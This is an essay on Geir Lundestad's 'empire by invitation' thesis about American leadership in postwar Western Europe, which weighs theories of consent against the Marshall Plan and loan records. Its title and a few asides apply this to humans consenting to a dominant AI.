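# Empire by invitation: European consent to American leadership after 1945, and what human consent to a dominant AI would require

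## The American position in Europe after 1945 and Lundestad's thesis

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad used the phrase "empire by invitation" to describe the dominant position that the United States acquired in Western Europe after the Second World War. Lundestad (1945–2023) taught at the University of Tromsø and later directed the Norwegian Nobel Institute. Scholars usually cite the version of the idea in his 1986 article *Empire by Invitation*, which covers the years from 1945 to 1952. He held that the United States built something like an empire in Western Europe, and that the governments living under it had for the most part asked the Americans to come. An invitation, in this sense, is a government's request for American money, troops or guarantees. Historians and political scientists have argued over the phrase ever since. Their debate raises the more general question of when a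 weak party's request to a strong one counts as consent. People may face that question again if they come to live alongside AI systems more powerful than themselves.

### The gap in power

In 1945 the United States accounted for about half of world output, on Lundestad's figures. The share was so large in good part because the war had ruined other economies, and it shrank as Europe and Japan recovered. In the meantime, European governments had to buy much of what they needed, from grain to machinery, from America with dollars they did not have. In a speech at Harvard in June 1947, reproduced in the National Archives' *Marshall Plan (1948)*, the American secretary of state, George Marshall, said that Europe's need for foreign food and other essentials over the next three or four years far exceeded its ability to pay, and that without substantial help it faced economic, social and political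 deterioration.

The United States was also the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain, the strongest West European state, had lost much of its income during the war. It had sold more than £1 billion of overseas investments to help pay for the fighting, and so lost earnings that had covered part of its import bill.

The main events of the period follow. The dates from 1947 on mostly come from the State Department's *NATO Chronology, 1947-1999* (1999).

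- **May 1945:** Germany surrenders, and American, British, French and Soviet forces occupy the country.
- **August 1945:** The United States drops two atomic bombs on Japan.
- **12 March 1947:** President Truman proposes military and economic aid to Greece and Turkey. Congress approves it in May.
- **5 June 1947:** Marshall offers American help for a European recovery programme.
- **February 1948:** Communists take power in Czechoslovakia.
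- **17 March 1948:** Five West European states sign the Brussels Treaty.
- **3 April 1948:** Truman signs the act that sets up the Marshall Plan.
- **24 June 1948:** The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin. American aircraft supply the city until the blockade ends the following May.
- **4 April 1949:** Twelve states sign the North Atlantic Treaty.
- **19 December 1950:** With the Korean War under way, NATO's foreign ministers appoint General Eisenhower as supreme commander.
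- **4 April 1951:** The US Senate approves sending four army divisions to Europe.
- **18 February 1952:** Greece and Turkey join NATO.

The Marshall Plan gave American aid to sixteen West European countries between 1948 and 1951. The aid came to about $13 billion, or roughly $180 billion in today's money according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan*. Most of it was grants, as Ritschl notes in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*.

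The Brussels Treaty was a mutual defence pact between Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The United States did not sign it. Its drafters named only Germany as a possible aggressor. According to CVCE's *NATO*, the signatories soon saw that they could not repel a Soviet attack on their own.

The North Atlantic Treaty created NATO, which joined those five countries to the United States, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Norway and Portugal. The State Department's *The Need for a Transatlantic Partnership* describes this as the end of a 150-year American tradition of keeping out of European alliances.

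It was also a guarded step, since the United States promised the Europeans less than they had promised one another. Under the Brussels Treaty, as published by NATO, the signatories must give any of their number attacked in Europe "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in the United Nations treaty series, the parties agree to regard an attack on one as an attack on all, but each then takes only "such action as it deems necessary". The Senate, protective of its constitutional powers, would accept nothing more binding. The Europeans still kept asking for American help. According to NATO's chronology for 1949, the Brussels powers, Denmark, Italy and Norway requested military and financial assistance from the United States before the North Atlantic Treaty came into force.

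### The three schools that Lundestad answered

By the 1980s historians had been arguing for a generation over who started the Cold War. In *The United States and the Cold War 1941-53*, Crockatt (1989) sorts the American side of the debate into three schools, which appeared in roughly the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. He warns that historians within each school disagreed with one another, and that the older schools remained active after newer ones appeared.

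The traditionalists, whom Crockatt calls orthodox, saw the American move into Europe as a response to Soviet expansion. In their view, the old European powers had collapsed, the Soviet Union was moving into the gap or threatening to, and the United States had little choice but to take on a larger role. They disagreed among themselves about Soviet motives. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist who later became President Carter's national security adviser, saw a militant ideology that was unlikely to moderate. The realists, among them the diplomat George Kennan, gave at least as much weight to the Soviet wish for security. They also complained that Americans conducted foreign policy as a branch of morals, but this was a complaint about style, and both camps agreed on the need to meet a Soviet threat.

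The revisionist William Appleman Williams argued in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (1959) that the United States had started the Cold War and that Soviet aims had been defensive and limited. He thought capitalism drove American expansion, because leaders who feared another depression sought foreign markets for what the country could not sell at home. Other revisionists put more of the blame on Truman's personality or on a strident anti-communism. The revisionists agreed that the United States had acted unilaterally, and so could have acted otherwise. The Vietnam War brought their views close to the centre of the debate.

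Post-revisionism dates from a book that John Lewis Gaddis published in 1972. Drawing on many newly opened documents, Gaddis and others accepted that economic motives had mattered but denied that they had been decisive. They were struck by how hesitantly the United States had taken up its new role. Gaddis still held the Soviet Union mainly responsible for the breakdown of the wartime alliance, while Daniel Yergin, whom Crockatt places in the same school, was much more critical of Truman. *The New Cold War Debate*, in The National Interest, highlights Gaddis's view that European policymakers feared the Soviet threat at least as much as the Americans did. A number of historians, many of them British, went further and argued that in 1945 and early 1946 the United States had wanted to mediate between Britain and the Soviet Union, and that Britain had to coax it into leading the West.

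This last group stands closest to Lundestad. Crockatt observes that traditionalists and revisionists both treated the Cold War as the result of one power acting upon another. That account gives West Europeans very little role. If we recognize that they had aims of their own, we can agree with the revisionists that American power expanded enormously but still reject their picture of the United States imposing itself on the continent. Writing three years after Lundestad's article, Crockatt similarly complains that revisionists overlook how much of the pressure for American involvement in Western Europe's economy came from Europeans. He adds that business interests and many Republicans in Congress opposed the Marshall Plan as a waste of American resources, which fits badly with the search for markets as an explanation.

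### Lundestad's two claims and their limits

Lundestad argued that American expansion in the first years after the war was more striking than Soviet expansion. He also argued that if the American expansion produced an empire, it was largely an empire by invitation.

He based the comparison with the Soviet Union on how far each country's influence reached. American influence was strong in most parts of the world, whereas the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas, vast as those were. The article touches on Asia and Africa but deals mainly with Western Europe, because the change there was so abrupt. In 1939 the United States had no European alliance. Twelve years later, an American general commanded the forces of one, and American divisions were on their way to join them.

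"Striking" is a loose measure, though. Lundestad is surely right if it means breadth or distance travelled from the pre-war position, but not if it means depth of control. Moscow decided who governed in Poland and Romania, and Washington had nothing like that power in Belgium or Norway. Lundestad did not deny this, and his claim about invitation is meant to describe the difference in how the two powers gained their influence.

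People who borrow the phrase tend to drop the qualifications to that claim. "To a large extent" allows for pressure, and for cases where nobody asked. Lundestad also insisted that Washington had its own motives and that no European government ever forced it into anything. The American documents support him. Marshall told his Harvard audience that the consequences of European collapse for the American economy "should be apparent to all", and Congress wrote the national interest of the United States into the opening line of the act that followed. A European request therefore cannot by itself explain an American commitment, though it does explain why the commitment met so little resistance. It may also explain some of the timing, which would have to be checked against the diplomatic records.

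Washington also chose whom to help. In his 2012 book on American power, Lundestad cited the withholding of post-war aid from the Czechoslovak government as a case of the United States failing a democracy whose policies it disliked. Wohlforth, Layne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 5* (2014) contains reviews of the book and a reply from Lundestad. In one review, Robert Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, objected that the coalition in Prague had followed a pro-Soviet line, and that it was Moscow that later made it withdraw from the Marshall Plan discussions. Lundestad answered that the United States broke with Prague in the autumn of 1946, before the Marshall Plan existed and well before the communist coup. If he is right about the date, Washington turned away from an elected government by its own choice, not because of a Soviet veto.

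Lundestad's account in the 1980s also limited the American empire to about thirty years, which would put its end somewhere in the 1970s. He does not seem to have kept to this estimate. In the 2014 exchange he described the United States as declining but "still in a league of its own", and he maintained that in many parts of the world its influence had lasted longer than that of the British or Soviet empires. Since Soviet influence in Eastern Europe lasted more than thirty years, he had either come to date the American empire differently or was no longer measuring the same thing. It is unclear from his reply which was the case.

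### The dispute over the word "empire"

In the strict sense, an empire is the rule of one political society over another, usually through conquest. Nobody thinks the United States had an empire of that kind in Western Europe. Scholars often call great influence short of direct rule "hegemony" or "informal empire". Lundestad preferred "empire" and broadened its meaning. In his 2012 book, as Lieber quotes it, the word means a hierarchical system of relationships in which one power is clearly much stronger than any other and exercises "considerable influence". The weaker states remain formally independent. He always put the word in quotation marks when he applied it to the United States, as a reviewer of *The Rise and Decline of the American "Empire"* noted in Times Higher Education.

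James Lebovic, another reviewer in the roundtable, calls "hegemon" the polite word for "empire". Lundestad widened the term "empire" because he thought its bad name rested partly on a misreading of history, Lebovic explains. The Chinese, Roman and British empires governed more loosely, and left more to local rulers, than people usually suppose. If so, American leadership after the war resembled Roman rule more than it first appears.

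Lieber objected that a sphere of influence is not an empire and that influence is not the same as direct control, so Lundestad's occasional talk of American "rule" over its allies misdescribes the relationship. He compared Hungary with France. When Hungary's leaders tried to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded and fought in the streets of Budapest, and the prime minister, Imre Nagy, was later executed. France met with criticism and recrimination when Charles de Gaulle took it out of NATO's integrated military command ten years later. Lieber thought that a definition of empire broad enough to cover both relationships leaves out the most important thing about them.

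In his brief reply, Lundestad says Lieber cited Czechoslovakia in 1968. Lieber had actually cited Hungary, but the mistake hardly matters because the Soviet Union sent in its army both times. Lundestad repeats the distinction from his book that the Soviet Union largely imposed its rule, British rule survived because people did not oppose it, and the weaker countries frequently invited American rule. He says he uses one word for all three because American influence in many regions went deeper and spread wider than Soviet or British influence.

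Lundestad concedes more here than he rebuts. Lieber had asked what happens to a state that tries to leave, and Lundestad answered by describing how the great power came in. How it came in does not determine whether the state can leave. A government may invite a protector and later find that it cannot make the protector leave, or may have one imposed on it and later be free to go.

Lieber's further objection is harder to settle. Lundestad himself remarks on the gap between America's vast strength and its much more limited influence, even over its friends, and Lieber takes that gap as evidence against calling America an empire at all. Dobson and Marsh, who ask the same question about Europe after 1950, find support for his view, since Washington could not topple inconvenient leaders there, build client states, or settle outcomes with aid. Lebovic argues from similar evidence that defiance and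 compromise were constant features of American dominance even at its height, so allies who go their own way are no sign that it is failing. He may be right, but if obedience and disobedience are both compatible with empire, we learn from the word that one state was much stronger than the others, but little about what it could make them do.

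## When an invitation from a weaker party counts as consent

Lundestad's case rests on European requests for American help. A request is good evidence that a government preferred what it asked for to going without, but of little else. A shopkeeper might ask the local gang for protection after a year of broken windows, for example, without freely accepting its authority. To judge whether West Europeans consented to American leadership, we need an account of consent. Most of the work on consent comes from philosophers who were asking whether ordinary citizens have ever consented to their own governments.

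In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where only the person consenting is normally free to act. The person consenting also takes on a duty not to interfere. A government does this when it agrees to foreign bases on its soil. Consent in this sense is a deliberate act and has little to do with affection. Being fond of Americans doesn't authorise anything, and a population can grumble about an American base that it has authorised.

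### The six conditions

Valid consent has to meet six conditions: authority, information, alternatives, independence, scope and revocability. They come from several writers, none of whom lists all six. Many of the best examples are in *Of the Original Contract*, a 1748 essay in which the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that governments owe their authority to an agreement with the people. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, but said it had hardly ever occurred.

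The authority condition requires that whoever agrees is entitled to speak for those who will be bound. Hume pointed out that in the English Revolution of 1688, which its admirers held up as a free choice of ruler, a majority of seven hundred men chose for nearly ten million. He thought most of the ten million went along willingly, but nobody had left the matter to them. The same problem arises when states consent. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the view that state consent makes an international body legitimate, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot confer it. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, gives state consent more weight, because states are still the main means by which ordinary people can hold large institutions to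 account. For the same reason, he wants the consenting state to be highly representative. On either view, the signature of Portugal, a dictatorship when it joined NATO, counts for less than Norway's. Elections do not entirely solve the problem because, as Simmons notes, a majority vote binds the people who voted no, and theories of consent are meant to rule out binding people without their agreement.

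Under the information condition, those who agree must understand what they are agreeing to. Simmons holds that nobody can consent by accident, so even silence must be deliberate. He imagines a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on a Tuesday and asks for objections. The directors' silence is consent, provided they are awake, know that they may object, know how to do so, and know when it will be too late. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who already knows a country's ruler and laws when he settles there. An alliance is harder to know in advance, because much depends on how the stronger state will behave in ten or twenty years, which even its own leaders cannot know.

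The alternatives condition requires that refusal leave an acceptable option and that the stronger party not have wrongly made that option worse. Hume denied that a poor artisan accepts his government just by staying in the country, because someone who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot simply leave. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to get off. Remaining on board does not show that the man consents to the rule of the ship's master. Simmons's chairman now invites objectors to signal their dissent by cutting off an arm, so the directors' silence would not count as consent. It would still count if they feared only that the chairman might not give them a lift to the station. Simmons admits that he cannot say exactly where the line falls between these cases.

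The demand for an acceptable option is too strong if taken strictly, though. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, but nobody thinks her consent is void. In a case Christiano discusses, a bystander could save a drowning swimmer with little effort or risk but first demands a very high price, and the swimmer agrees. The bystander did not cause the danger, but he had a duty to help and used the danger to extract money, so Christiano thinks the promise creates little obligation to pay. A surgeon who charges the usual fee does not exploit the patient's danger in this way. So when nobody is to blame for a bad alternative, consent can authorise the rescue, but it does not show that the terms were fair.

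Someone whose wish to agree was planted by somebody else would pass all the tests so far. The independence condition is meant to prevent this by requiring that the party that benefits from the agreement did not produce the wish to agree. Hume described how a ruler can produce that wish without any plot. People first obey a new ruler from fear and necessity, get used to the ruling family over the years, and eventually consent willingly because they believe that long possession has given it a right to rule. The condition is difficult to apply, since every government gets its wishes from somewhere and allies influence one another all the time. It excludes a wish that the stronger party manufactured, for instance by secretly funding newspapers or keeping rival politicians out of office, but it cannot sensibly exclude one won by open argument.

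Under the scope condition, consent covers only stated powers, not whatever the stronger party later wants. Buchanan and Keohane call it "clearly inadequate" to say that the public has consented in some very general way to everything that officials do. Voters choose a government, the government appoints delegates, the delegates set up an organisation, and the organisation's staff make decisions that no voter has heard of. Each step weakens the original authorisation. The Atlantic alliance took such a step in December 1950, when the foreign ministers had to agree separately to an American supreme commander because the 1949 treaty did not mention one.

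Finally, the revocability condition requires that a party can later withdraw its consent without unbearable consequences. Having good alternatives when it signs does not guarantee this, since they may be gone twenty years later. Hume recalled that the emperor Tiberius treated a Roman knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and that the old Muscovites forbade foreign travel on pain of death. Buchanan and Keohane want the consent of democratic states to be ongoing, and suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the treaties that bind them.

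Staying in an alliance might count as consent, since members are free to leave. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke made a similar argument about citizens, claiming that merely travelling on a country's highways was tacit consent to its government. Most political philosophers now reject this idea, although *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) defends a version of it against the objection that staying is rarely intentional, informed or voluntary. The idea seems more promising for states than for Hume's artisan, because governments employ diplomats and lawyers to review their treaties. But Simmons thinks that Locke confused giving consent with accepting benefits. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to abide by the umpire's decisions because he is taking part, even if he never agreed to. Similarly, a government that took Marshall aid may have owed Washington something, but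 it does not follow that it had consented to American leadership.

Hume would have found the whole list too demanding for politics. He concluded that real consent is so rare that governments must also have some other foundation. Buchanan and Keohane reach a similar conclusion about international bodies. They presume that a body needs the consent of democracies, but they also ask whether it avoids persistent serious injustice, brings benefits that the alternatives would not, and sticks to its declared purposes. American leadership might therefore have been worth supporting even if it failed the test of consent, but then the invitations would not have justified it.

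### What a yes leaves out

The alternatives condition matters most for Lundestad's thesis, and an example with invented numbers helps show why. Suppose a great power offers a small state protection on terms that would make its position worth 60 to it. If the small state refuses, it stands alone with a position worth 20, which is its outside option. Its government accepts and gains 40. Now suppose the outside option falls to 5 and the great power offers much worse terms, worth 10 to the small state. The government accepts again, because 10 is more than 5.

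| Outside option | Value of the deal | Gain from accepting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | −10 | No |

A government accepts a deal whenever it prefers the deal to its best alternative. Acceptance alone therefore shows that the deal was better than the alternative, but not how good either was. Accepting a good deal and accepting a poor one because the alternative was worse might look identical in the archives, even in the expressions of gratitude.

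The reason the outside option fell also matters. If bad harvests or a third country's army cut it from 20 to 5, the great power is driving a hard bargain, perhaps a shameful one, but the small state is still better off than it would be without the great power. If the great power caused the fall, by closing its markets or arming a hostile neighbour, the small state ends up with 10 when it would have had 20 if left alone, so its consent counts for about as much as the shopkeeper's.

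The American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this distinction in *Coercion* (1969). An offer improves on what would otherwise happen to the recipient, and a threat makes it worse. The difficulty is deciding what would otherwise happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day. The owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when the two comparisons give different answers, we should use the one the slave would prefer. Similarly, a deal worth 10 looks like an offer compared with 5 and a threat compared with 20. We can't say which it is until we know whether the small state was entitled to the 20.

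The arithmetic also gives protectors a motive to interfere with a client's outside option. If protection is worth 60 before any payment, a protector can charge at most 40 when the outside option is worth 20, and 55 when it is worth 5. The protector may not need to interfere, though. A small state that relies on a protector for twenty years may let its own forces decline until standing alone is worth only 5, much as people might let their skills lapse once an AI system did the work better. The protector can then cut the value of the deal from 60 to 10 without losing the client.

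The party with the most at stake often has the least power over the terms, because it would lose the most by walking away. Christiano calls this one of the most fundamental puzzles of free exchange. He goes further than the alternatives condition and holds that fair negotiation excludes pressure that comes from great differences in economic and military strength. Buchanan and Keohane say something similar about the World Trade Organization: a weak democracy hardly joins voluntarily when staying out would do it so much harm. By that standard, few treaties between a large state and a small one have ever been fair. That may well be true, but it does not help us distinguish the Marshall Plan from the Warsaw Pact. It is more useful to ask who worsened the weaker party's alternatives, and by how much. In Western Europe, the war had done most of that damage by 1947, but Washington could still make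 matters better or worse through its decisions about loans and supplies, and could choose how hard to bargain.

### Why weaker states comply

People obey the law out of fear, habit and attachment, as Simmons observes in *Political Obligation and Authority*, and they also cite the legitimate authority of their governments. States go along with stronger states for equally mixed reasons. Four accounts of the American case each identify a different reason.

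The political scientist G. John Ikenberry thinks the weaker states struck a bargain. A country that has just won a great war can try to dominate weaker states or can withdraw, and they have reason to fear both. It can also win their cooperation by limiting its own power in ways they will believe. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, describes two bargains. In the one he calls realist, the United States gives its partners protection and access to its markets and technology, and they give it diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the liberal one, they accept American leadership, and the United States agrees to follow common rules and consult them. He thinks they could trust it to do so partly because American government is so open that foreigners can see decisions coming and lobby against them. Organisations such as NATO also made American power more predictable and American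 commitments more credible.

Realist theory, especially in the version of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, predicts that weaker states will band together against the strongest one. As part of his evidence, Ikenberry (2001) points out in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* that America's allies did not do this after the Soviet Union collapsed, and seemed more worried that the Americans might drift away. But the absence of a counterweight is compatible with domination as well as with contentment, since, as Ikenberry himself remarks, the weaker states in a coercive empire cannot form one even if they want to. It would be better evidence if the United States had badly wanted something, found that the common rules prevented it, and given it up. Allied cooperation should also fall when Washington stops consulting, even if American power has not changed. The presidency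 of George W. Bush was a difficult test for Ikenberry's theory. In *Liberal Leviathan*, he recalls that the strong version had the United States so tightly bound to its partners that it could not break loose, and concedes that the Bush administration tried to do so. He falls back on a weaker version, in which a president can try but will suffer consequences.

David Lake, another American political scientist, puts less weight on rules. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) he argues that a dominant state earns authority by providing order, above all security, and that the states that benefit come to see its commands as rightful. He measured American authority over other countries partly by the number of American troops stationed there. Countries that scored high spent less on their own defence and were more likely to join American-led wars. The low defence spending gives Lake some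 support, since a government that expected its protector to leave would have good reason to arm. But American troops were in Germany as occupiers before they were there as guests, and counting them doesn't show which they were. Stronger support would come from cases where governments followed American instructions they disliked when Washington could not easily have punished them for refusing.

A third explanation goes back to Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who wrote about "hegemony" in Mussolini's prisons. He meant rule that works mainly through consent, because the ruled have come to see their rulers' interests as everyone's. The Canadian political scientist Robert Cox applied the idea to international relations in the 1980s. If he is right, an invitation may show how complete the domination is, since the people who issue it have already absorbed the stronger state's view of the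 world. Ikenberry came close to this position in 1990, when he and Charles Kupchan described how the elites of weaker states can adopt a dominant state's norms as their own.

If this is what happened in Western Europe, the invitations failed the independence condition. But the theory is hard to test, because its defenders can explain acceptance as a product of hegemony and refusal as resistance to it. We should therefore look at causes and timing. The theory gains support if European politicians moved towards American views after receiving American money, training or pressure, while similar politicians who received none did not move. Requests made before any American effort at persuasion count against it. It fits badly with the British officials who persuaded a hesitant Washington to become involved in Europe in 1945 and early 1946.

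Ronald Robinson, a historian of the British Empire, argued in a 1972 essay that European colonial rule depended on local collaborators as much as on European strength. Princes, landowners, merchants and clerks supplied taxes, soldiers and obedience, and received something in return. Without them, the thousand or so British officials of the Indian Civil Service could not have administered some three hundred million people. Some rulers asked for British protection. Khama, who ruled the Bangwato in what is now Botswana, welcomed it in 1885 as a defence against Boer settlers. Ten years later he and two other rulers travelled to London to plead with the government not to hand their lands over to Cecil Rhodes's company. The country remained a British protectorate until 1966.

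Robinson's argument is a serious challenge to Lundestad, who used invitation to distinguish American rule from British. If colonial empires also had invitations, an invitation alone cannot show that an empire is benign. Lundestad's best defence is to look at who did the inviting and whether they could change their minds, which are matters of authority and revocability. Robinson's account would fit Western Europe if the gains had gone mainly to the small groups that invited the Americans. It also matters what Washington did when its friends lost power, since Robinson thought that Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 because the local regime it had worked through was collapsing.

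### Fear or acceptance

The Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the most direct attack on Ikenberry's bargain. In *The Rules-Based International Order* (2025), he grants that NATO made the American commitment to Europe firmer and more permanent, but denies that it restrained the United States. Washington set up a separate American command in Europe so that it could act alone if it had to. In Trachtenberg's view, the Americans were limited because they could not build an effective counterweight to the Soviet Union without European cooperation, and this would have been true with or without an institution.

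He also denies that Europeans ever accepted the United States as a leader with a right to command. When they deferred to it, he writes, it was "because they were afraid of what the United States might do". He cites Charles de Gaulle, who thought that the Americans were in Europe for their own reasons and that Europeans owed them nothing in return. De Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, later said that Europe's security did not depend on its "degree of docility" towards Washington.

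De Gaulle is an awkward example for Trachtenberg, however. He certainly rejected American command, but he does not seem to have been afraid. If the Americans would protect Europe however it behaved, there was little to fear from annoying them. Trachtenberg adds that most Europeans did not go quite so far.

The best reply to Trachtenberg uses his own evidence. He lists several American plans that Europeans blocked or delayed, including a European army and the rapid rearmament of West Germany, and frightened governments do not usually behave like that. He also says that NATO let countries away from the front line, such as France, break with Washington without worrying too much about losing the protection they had come to depend on. If so, something other than fear must explain why those countries cooperated as much as they did. West Germany was on the front line, so if fear produced deference,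 it should have deferred more than France. It generally did, but it had also lost a war and been founded under occupation, so fear is not the only possible explanation.

Fear of losing a benefit is different from coercion. The small state that goes from 20 to 60 under protection has strong reason to stay on good terms with its protector. It may dread going back to 20, but that doesn't make its consent less valid. The fear would undermine consent if the protector had worsened the state's alternative to protection, or owed it the protection anyway.

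Trachtenberg's evidence could support a stronger argument than the one he makes. In the 1950s President Eisenhower, de Gaulle and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, were all drawn to the idea of a Western Europe that defended itself. That would have required West Germany to have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union would not tolerate. Under President Kennedy, he argues, the United States and the Soviet Union came to a tacit understanding that West Germany would remain non-nuclear. American troops then had to stay, because the West Germans could not defend themselves. On this account, the United States helped to close off the main alternative to its own protection. It may not have wronged anyone, since the alternative might have led to war. But a West German government that accepted American troops after 1963 had fewer other choices than it might have had, partly because of the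 United States.

How much this weakens Ikenberry's argument depends on which of his two bargains we mean. An exchange of protection for support does not require anyone to believe in America's right to lead, and Trachtenberg's evidence does little to challenge it. The liberal bargain does require something like that belief, and there the evidence is mixed. Trachtenberg's article opens with Christoph Heusgen, the chairman of the Munich Security Conference, breaking down in tears in February 2025 as he defended the rules-based order after a hostile speech by the American vice president, J. D. Vance. Heusgen obviously believed in something, but it may have been the rules more than American leadership of them, and one retired diplomat's reaction in 2025 is weak evidence of what cabinets believed in 1949.

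If fear was the main motive, the most exposed countries should have deferred most, and deference should have faded whenever the Soviet danger receded or the issue was too small for Washington to punish anyone over. If Europeans accepted America's right to lead, they should have gone along even then, and objected most when the Americans failed to consult them. Private papers may be better evidence than behaviour. A minister who gave way might have written to colleagues that the Americans would otherwise take their troops home, or that the leader of the alliance was entitled to decide. Public statements are less reliable, because ministers had reason to tell Washington that they agreed with it and to tell their own parliaments that they had had no choice.

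## Diplomatic records of the Marshall Plan

Many of the private papers on the Marshall Plan survive, and much of the American side is in print. The State Department published 146 documents on the Plan (by the numbering in the contents list, *Europe*) in volume III for 1947 of its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Historians can use such papers to establish who asked for American help, when, and for what, and to compare what ministers said in private with what they told parliament. They cannot determine from the papers what those ministers would have done with a better option, because governments rarely write plans for options they do not have.

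The volume also consists of American records, so European opinion mostly appears in it second hand. Ambassador Jefferson Caffery begins one telegram, *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State* (1947), with "The British tell me" and then reports what the French seem to think. Caffery wanted the Plan to succeed and the Europeans wanted American money, so everybody had reason to sound agreeable. Complaints and refusals in these telegrams are therefore stronger evidence than expressions of gratitude.

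### Loans before the Plan

European governments were asking for money well before Marshall spoke. During the war, the United States had supplied its allies through Lend-Lease without requiring payment on delivery. Truman ended the program in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, and Britain sent the economist John Maynard Keynes to Washington. Keynes hoped for a gift or, failing that, an interest-free loan. He got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, repayable over fifty years, and a further $650 million of credit to settle the Lend-Lease account. He defended the terms in the House of Lords that December, in a speech quoted in the British Foreign Office historians' *What's the Context?* (2020). He said Americans had "never accepted any literal principle of equal sacrifice" among the allies, and asked whether the British had.

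Whether Washington worsened Britain's position by ending Lend-Lease depends on what Britain was entitled to expect. Nozick ran into the same difficulty with his example of the slave and owner. Congress had voted the supplies for a war that was now over, but Britain had let its exports collapse in order to fight and had almost no time to rebuild them.

The loan came with a condition about convertibility, the right to exchange one currency for another. Countries that sold goods to Britain were often paid in pounds they could spend only in Britain and the other countries that used sterling, and American exporters wanted those customers. Section 7, as reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Editorial Notes*, required Britain to complete new exchange arrangements within a year of the agreement taking effect, so that foreigners could change pounds from current trade into dollars. The two governments could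 agree on a later date in exceptional cases.

According to the State Department's notes on the negotiations, the Americans first wanted convertibility by the end of June 1946, then accepted British arguments for the end of that year. When the British proposed having no fixed date, the Americans offered the one-year term as a compromise. In the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1946), Britain also promised that until the end of 1951 it would not take long-term loans from Commonwealth governments on terms better for the lender than the American ones, which made it harder to borrow elsewhere.

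The deadline fell on 15 July 1947. About three weeks earlier, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Lewis Douglas and William Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, reported that Britain was losing $80 million a week, while the British were planning on $60 million. At the current rate, a credit that was supposed to be available until 1951 would be gone by the end of the year. According to the American minutes, *Summary of Third Meeting of Under Secretary Clayton and Ambassador* (1947), the chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, told Clayton on 26 June that the agreement's timetable was "so wrong", though he did not blame the Americans for it.

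Britain went ahead with convertibility anyway. On 29 July Dalton assured the Commons that the drain had not changed substantially since the deadline (Hansard, 1947). Four days later the British chargé in Washington asked for urgent talks and offered to invoke the loan's consultation clause (*The British Chargé (Balfour) to the Secretary of State*). The government suspended convertibility on 20 August. The Spectator's *Crisis and Action* (1947) remarked that no expert had foreseen all the devices foreigners would use to turn pounds into dollars, and that Dalton had foreseen less than most. About $400 million of the loan remained, but Britain could not draw on it again until December, after the American treasury secretary had cleared the matter with senior members of Congress (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

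In *An Exchange Rate History of the United Kingdom*, Naef writes that the United States forced convertibility on Britain. The 1945 negotiations support him, since the British accepted a fixed date only to get the loan. The papers from 1947 are more mixed. In June, the State Department heard from London that the British meant to meet the obligation and would probably ask for more time for only a few countries. But American officials had already warned them that any broader relief would have to go through Congress, which would have discouraged most governments from asking. The convertibility clause was also not the only cause of the dollar drain. Britain was buying far more from the Americas than it sold there, and Dalton pointed out that several countries could transfer their sterling before July. Nothing in these telegrams suggests that Washington wanted to weaken Britain. Still, a condition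 the Americans had insisted on helped use up British dollars as talks on new aid were beginning.

France negotiated a loan in Washington in the spring of 1946. The papers of Jean Monnet, who took part, include a copy of the British terms, catalogued as the Fondation Jean Monnet's *Financial agreement* (1945). Italy and the smaller countries borrowed too. Lundestad calculated that Western Europe received more American aid in an average year between 1945 and 1947 than it did under the Marshall Plan. The comparison slightly favors the earlier period. It depends on whether we count money promised or money spent, since Britain had drawn only about $2 billion of its loan by the end of June 1947, and most of the early aid had to be repaid. It is still good evidence for Lundestad's main point that Europeans were asking for and getting American money two years before anybody in Washington had a plan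 for the continent.

### From Harvard to the Paris conference

The Plan itself began with the Americans. The State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records a meeting of senior officials to discuss it on 28 May 1947, a week before Marshall's speech. Clayton warned that Europe faced economic, social and political disintegration, which would cut American exports, pile up surpluses and lead to a depression at home. His warning strongly supports William Appleman Williams's argument that the search for foreign markets drove American policy. Clayton wanted the United States to spend $6–7 billion a year for three years, and wanted the Europeans to break down the economic barriers between them.

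The officials disagreed about who should take the lead. George Kennan, who ran the department's new planning staff, thought Europeans must acknowledge "responsibility and parentage", or their politicians would blame every failure on the United States. Two of his colleagues doubted that Europeans could agree on anything sound. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist, suggested putting "strong pressure" on the Europeans to write their own plan by telling them Congress would pay for nothing else. Clayton had just written in a memorandum that the United States must run the show, and an interviewer later quoted the phrase to him in *Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton* (2014).

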